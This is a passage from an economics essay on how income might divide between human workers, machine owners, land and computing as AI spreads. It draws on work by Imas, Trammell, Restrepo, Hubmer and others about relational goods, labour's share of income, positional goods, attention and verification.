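A seller could create this kind of exclusivity for a good made entirely by machines. The clothing brand Supreme already sells fairly ordinary clothes in small quantities at high prices. To show that human makers matter, Imas relies on newer work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made art and 21 per cent to the value of AI-made art. Imas attributes the difference to people assuming that AI can always make another copy.

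The preference for human work extends beyond prints, at least in what people say. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated paintings and music lower, and found news headlines less credible, when they believed AI had made them. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

People do not always act on such preferences. The economist Martin Abel and his co-authors found that people would pay no more for writing labelled as human than for writing labelled as AI-written. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more.

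The preference for human-made work may also depend on seeing it next to AI-made work. Columbia Business School describes an exercise in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. But the human label raised a work's value only when people saw it alongside work with the AI label. Such comparisons could become routine as AI art spreads.

Little in these studies applies to nurses or teachers. A nurse's value to a patient doesn't come from other patients going without one. If patients keep paying for human nurses once machines can do the medical work equally well, it will be for reasons that the exclusivity experiments don't test, such as trust or company.

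### Why new goods could leave performers behind

Phil Trammell, who asked Patel to imagine the Mongolian predicting a world of machines, has set out when spending would move to human work and when it would not. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which the research group Forethought published, he writes a person's total benefit as

N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person has and L the quantity of human work, such as concerts. N is the most benefit that the existing kinds of machine-made goods could ever provide, and e is about 2.718. The benefit of one more unit sets each price, as with Jevons's water. Human work's share of spending is therefore

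L × e^(−L) ÷ [L × e^(−L) + K × e^(−K/N)]

In the next table, human work stays at one unit per person while the quantity of machine-made goods grows tenfold. N stays at 10 in the middle column. In the last column, people keep inventing new kinds of machine-made goods, so N grows as fast as K.

| Machine-made goods per person | Share spent on human work, no new kinds of goods | Share spent on human work, with new kinds |
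|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In this example, nearly all spending ends up going to human work if no new goods appear, even though nobody needs that work to live and it can never provide more than a tenth of the benefit that machine-made goods can. Human work's share of spending falls almost to zero when new goods do appear.

Trammell thinks history fits the last column. In a comment below Imas's essay, he pointed out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers. The whole American arts, entertainment and recreation industry makes up 1.1 per cent of GDP, and its wages less than 0.6 per cent. New goods can draw money away from performers without imitating them. Trammell compares this to the original Coca-Cola, which made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and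 makes up less than a fifth now. Americans drink far more soda now, but much of the growth went to new drinks.

Imas replied that performers are a poor guide because the relational sector is much broader. By his count, its industries employ nearly 50 million Americans. He expects machines to take over the routine parts of jobs such as nursing, so people will pay mainly for the human part. He also rejects the comparison with the Middle Ages, because medieval lords had no cheap machine-made goods to choose instead of handmade ones. Rich people today have that choice and still spend heavily on human services.

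Trammell replied that the choices of today's rich show only what people want among the goods that exist now. He accepted that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen greatly over the centuries.

The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured how much of a nurse's pay is for being human. Hospitals employ nurses largely because no machine can do the job, so the figure of 50 million jobs doesn't show how many would remain if a machine could. Chess is a cleaner test because computers already play far better than people, yet Trammell grants that people spend more to watch humans than computers. But chess supports few professional players, and contests are a special case because much of the interest is in who wins.

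New goods could also help workers. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) explains why labour still earns a substantial share of income after centuries of automation, using a model in which demand keeps moving to more sophisticated goods. If such goods need skilled people before machines can make them, inventing them creates work. Trammell objects that people have kept their place in production because nothing else could do what human minds and hands do. They would lose that advantage if machines could do the same.

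### The finding that both sides use

In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), which Imas and Trammell both cite, Hubmer calculated the share of each good's price that goes to workers, including those who made its parts and materials. Richer American households spend relatively more on goods for which this share is high. In the 2018 version of the paper, the share of spending that goes to workers is 6 to 8 percentage points higher for a household at the 90th income percentile than for one at the 10th.

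Economic growth should therefore have raised labour's share of income, but the share was roughly stable from the 1950s until about 1980, then fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment, including software. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by 6.3 per cent a year, to about a fifth of its starting level after 25 years. He puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 1.35, which means machines made up a larger share of firms' costs as machines got cheaper.

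Most studies Jones and Tonetti drew on found an elasticity below one, which would have raised labour's share as equipment became cheaper. Hubmer's figure may be higher because it covers the whole supply chain, including firms that buy parts or services from suppliers that use more machines.

Imas draws on Hubmer to argue that people buy more human work as they get richer, and Trammell draws on the same work to argue that technology can outweigh this effect. Both describe Hubmer's results correctly. In Hubmer's account, the two forces balanced each other before 1980, and technology was stronger afterward. Past data can't show which will be stronger once AI changes both what machines cost and what they can do.

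### Restrepo's world of plentiful computing

In Restrepo's model, AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power:

work done = hours of human work + computing used ÷ c

The computing needed to replace an hour of human work, c, differs between tasks. Restrepo calls a task "bottleneck work" if output can keep growing only with more of it or a limitless rise in its value. His examples include producing energy, housing people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, as with crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

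As computing power grows, the economy needs more and more bottleneck work, but human hours are limited. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

In both cases computing puts a ceiling on wages. If replacing an hour of a worker's time takes 20 units of computing at $2 each, no employer will pay more than $40 for that hour. Workers who compete directly with machines earn the full $40, while those whose work remains entirely human earn less than the ceiling for their work, because otherwise firms would automate it.

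Labour's share of income then has a ceiling too:

labour's share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

If the economy has just enough computing to replace all human work, workers get at most half of all income. If it has 99 times that much, they get at most 1 per cent.

Restrepo quotes a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can do about 10^21 operations a second, and other estimates that a human brain does between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, matching eight billion brains would take between 80,000 and eight million times as much computing power. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips recently have, it would reach that level between about 2035 and 2040. Counting operations is a very crude way to compare computers with people, but it shows how quickly steady growth could close a gap this large.

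In this model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing, even though computing is the plentiful input. Its price does not rise without limit. The owners collect so much because they have a vast quantity of computing and it can easily replace workers. This contradicts the popular claim that value goes to whatever is scarce.

Wages in total are at least as high as before AI. Restrepo reasons that if workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole must earn at least as much outside it. Individual workers can still lose. Someone with a rare skill may earn a scarcity rent until AI can do the last task that requires the skill, and then lose that rent at once.

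These results depend on strong assumptions, including that a finite amount of computing can replace any worker, even a therapist. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would refuse a superhuman team of AI therapists, available at any hour, to see a person. If some patients would always refuse, no amount of computing could replace their therapist, and the cost of computing would not limit that therapist's pay. Wages in Imas's relational sector can keep up with a growing economy only if many customers insist on a person in this way.

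Restrepo also assumes that computing grows without limit, that markets are competitive and that only computing and human skill are scarce. If land and energy were also scarce, the zone without AI might not protect wages, because its workers would have to compete with AI companies for both.

### Land, energy and computing power

Imas acknowledges that land, energy and computing may absorb a lot of income. Of the three, land has the supply closest to fixed. Suppose land takes 10 per cent of all spending, and everything else becomes ten times cheaper relative to it. By the cost-share formula, land's share rises to 26 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between land and other things is 0.5, but falls to 3 per cent if the elasticity is 1.5.

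Landowners have not always taken a growing share of income. By Crafts's figures, their share in Britain fell during the Industrial Revolution. Trammell adds that farming now needs much less land to produce the same amount of food. Taller buildings also reduce the land needed for housing and offices, although planning laws often limit them. Beaches and city-centre sites are harder to replace. In countries where most families own their homes, many people would receive some of the gain from higher land prices, but tenants would pay for it.

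The supply of energy can grow much more easily. People have moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar panels, and AI could speed up the next change. The owner of a power station can therefore earn a scarcity rent only until rivals build another. Owners of oil or gas fields may earn one for longer if new sources remain more expensive.

The supply of computing power can grow as factories make more chips, but it also depends partly on politics. In a November 2026 column (listed in Chicago Booth, 2026), Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, discussed the push for moratoriums on American data centres. He wrote that a pause should aim "to buy time to implement the technology more deliberately". A pause would also protect existing data centres from new competitors and so raise the rents their owners can charge.

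Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. A worker who owns no land could still end up worse off.

### Goods that everyone can't have

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, which people value partly because others don't have them. If 100 families each want one of ten houses with a sea view, the ten highest bidders get them. If every family's income doubles, the same ten families will probably win and pay about twice as much. The sellers get the extra money, and still only ten families have a view.

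Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of any ranking. But people can create new rankings by starting new sports and clubs. Sellers can also create rank by limiting supply. In the final study by Imas and Madarász, a seller could have made more profit by turning away 40 of the 100 buyers at random, as long as a print cost at least $2 to supply. Some of the people turned away would have missed out on a print they wanted.

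Competition for rank need not create many jobs. Forethought cites Trammell's examples of people who compete by owning sports teams, famous restaurants or rocket companies. The very rich may instead compete over who has the most money. They would then invest their income in more machines, without buying anything that needs human labour.

Companies and governments compete in a similar way when they pay for lawyers, advertising or weapons. If both sides in a lawsuit hire twice as many lawyers, their chances of winning may stay the same. AI can make legal work much cheaper without reducing what people spend on lawsuits, because each side needs to keep up with the other. If AI did the work, that money would go to the owners of the machines.

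### Attention

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A person awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year, however many films and articles AI produces. If studios released ten times as many films and people spent the same time watching, the average film would be watched a tenth as much.

Attention is divided far more equally than land or money because everybody has about the same number of hours, but few people earn much from it. The owners of websites and apps attract it with free services and sell it to advertisers, so they collect most of the cash while users receive entertainment or information. They can do this only while users find it hard to switch services.

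AI could also save attention. Simon argued that an information system does this only if it takes in more information than it passes on. An assistant that turns 200 emails into a one-page summary saves its owner time, but if it also writes 200 new emails, it takes up the time of the people who read them.

Trammell argues that people's limited time could reduce demand for human work. Going to a concert takes an evening as well as money, and that evening becomes more valuable as other ways to spend it improve. Some people already prefer driverless taxis and would not switch even if a ride with a human driver were free. Similarly, a performer who charged nothing could still lose an audience to a machine-made film that people enjoyed more.

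An hour of another person's undivided attention will stay scarce because it takes an hour of that person's life. People can't, on average, receive more hours of it than they give. How much they can charge for it depends on how many customers insist on a human when a machine can also listen, and Imas and Restrepo disagree about this too.

### Checking and taking responsibility

The economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors argued in 2026 that as AI makes it cheap to do work, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce input. The reviewing of AI-written code is an early example. In theory, the most that a check is worth to a buyer is

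value of a check = chance of a fault × cost of the fault

If AI drafts contracts with a 5 per cent chance of a mistake that would cost $10,000, a lawyer's check that catches every mistake is worth $500. If better AI cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, the same check is worth $10. People who can check contracts may be as rare as before, but few customers will pay for their time.

Checking keeps its value where faults remain common or very expensive. A faulty bridge can do more harm than a faulty garden shed, so even a small chance of error in an AI's bridge design can justify an expensive inspection. The number of checks also rises with the amount of AI-made work. Total spending on checking could therefore grow even if most individual checks became nearly worthless.

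The supply of checkers can grow, as it can in coding, but laws can limit it by reserving the work for licence-holders. If every contract needs a licence-holder's signature, licence-holders can earn a scarcity rent even when their check adds almost nothing, until the law changes or more people qualify.

Customers may also want somebody to pay them if the work goes wrong. A person with a licence and savings to lose can promise that, but so can an insurance company, which needs capital and good records of past errors more than it needs human checkers. Some of the income from taking responsibility would then go to investors.

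Relational goods also depend on verification. If AI can imitate a handwritten letter or a human voice on the telephone, customers will pay more for the real thing only if they know they are getting it. Imas expects the new jobs to include certifying where things came from.

### People who own nothing scarce

Several readers of Imas's essay objected that the owners of AI would be too few to employ everyone else. Suppose five owners receive $9 million a year between them, and 95 other people live by selling human services to the owners and to each other. If everyone spends a share h of their income on these services, the workers' total income is

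$9 million × h ÷ (1 − h)

If h is 10 per cent, the 95 workers earn $1 million between them, or about $10,500 each, while each owner receives $1.8 million. If h is 50 per cent, the average worker earns about $95,000. The number of owners affects h, although it does not appear in the formula. Five people have limited time to enjoy services, and one who competes by investing will spend very little on them. They could raise h by keeping large household staffs, the kind of "servitude" some readers feared.

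A low wage buys more when goods are cheap, but only if housing is cheap too. A tenant might earn $3,000 a month and spend $1,000 on rent and $2,000 on other things. If pay falls by half to $1,500 and everything except housing becomes 90 per cent cheaper, rent and the same purchases together cost $1,200, leaving $300. If rent also rises to $1,400, the total is $1,600, and the tenant can no longer afford the same things.

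Restrepo suggests either sharing the owners' gains through a universal income or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the returns. Trammell and Patel argue for a global progressive tax on capital, which they call "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) notes that their argument involves several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, who really pays a tax and whether countries can cooperate.

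International cooperation matters most for poorer countries. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, and that the outlook is more worrying for economies built on producing commodities for them. He uses "commodity" for any standard product whose maker doesn't matter to the buyer, so the term covers clothes and phones as well as raw materials. If machines in rich countries can sew shirts for less than workers abroad, a country that exports shirts loses the money it used to pay for imports. Indian weavers lost foreign customers to British mills in a similar way.

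Countries with minerals that data centres or power grids need may gain, but the money will go first to governments and mining companies, and miners will share in it only if they are hard to replace. Human services are harder to export. Tourists can visit, teachers can give lessons by video, and nurses can move abroad and send money home if other countries let them in. But most cooks and carers depend on nearby customers, whose own incomes may have come from the lost exports.

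A universal income in the United States would not help these workers. Their own governments could tax AI only if its owners, data centres or customers were within their tax jurisdiction. A garment worker in a country with few of these would depend on whether richer countries chose to share the revenue.
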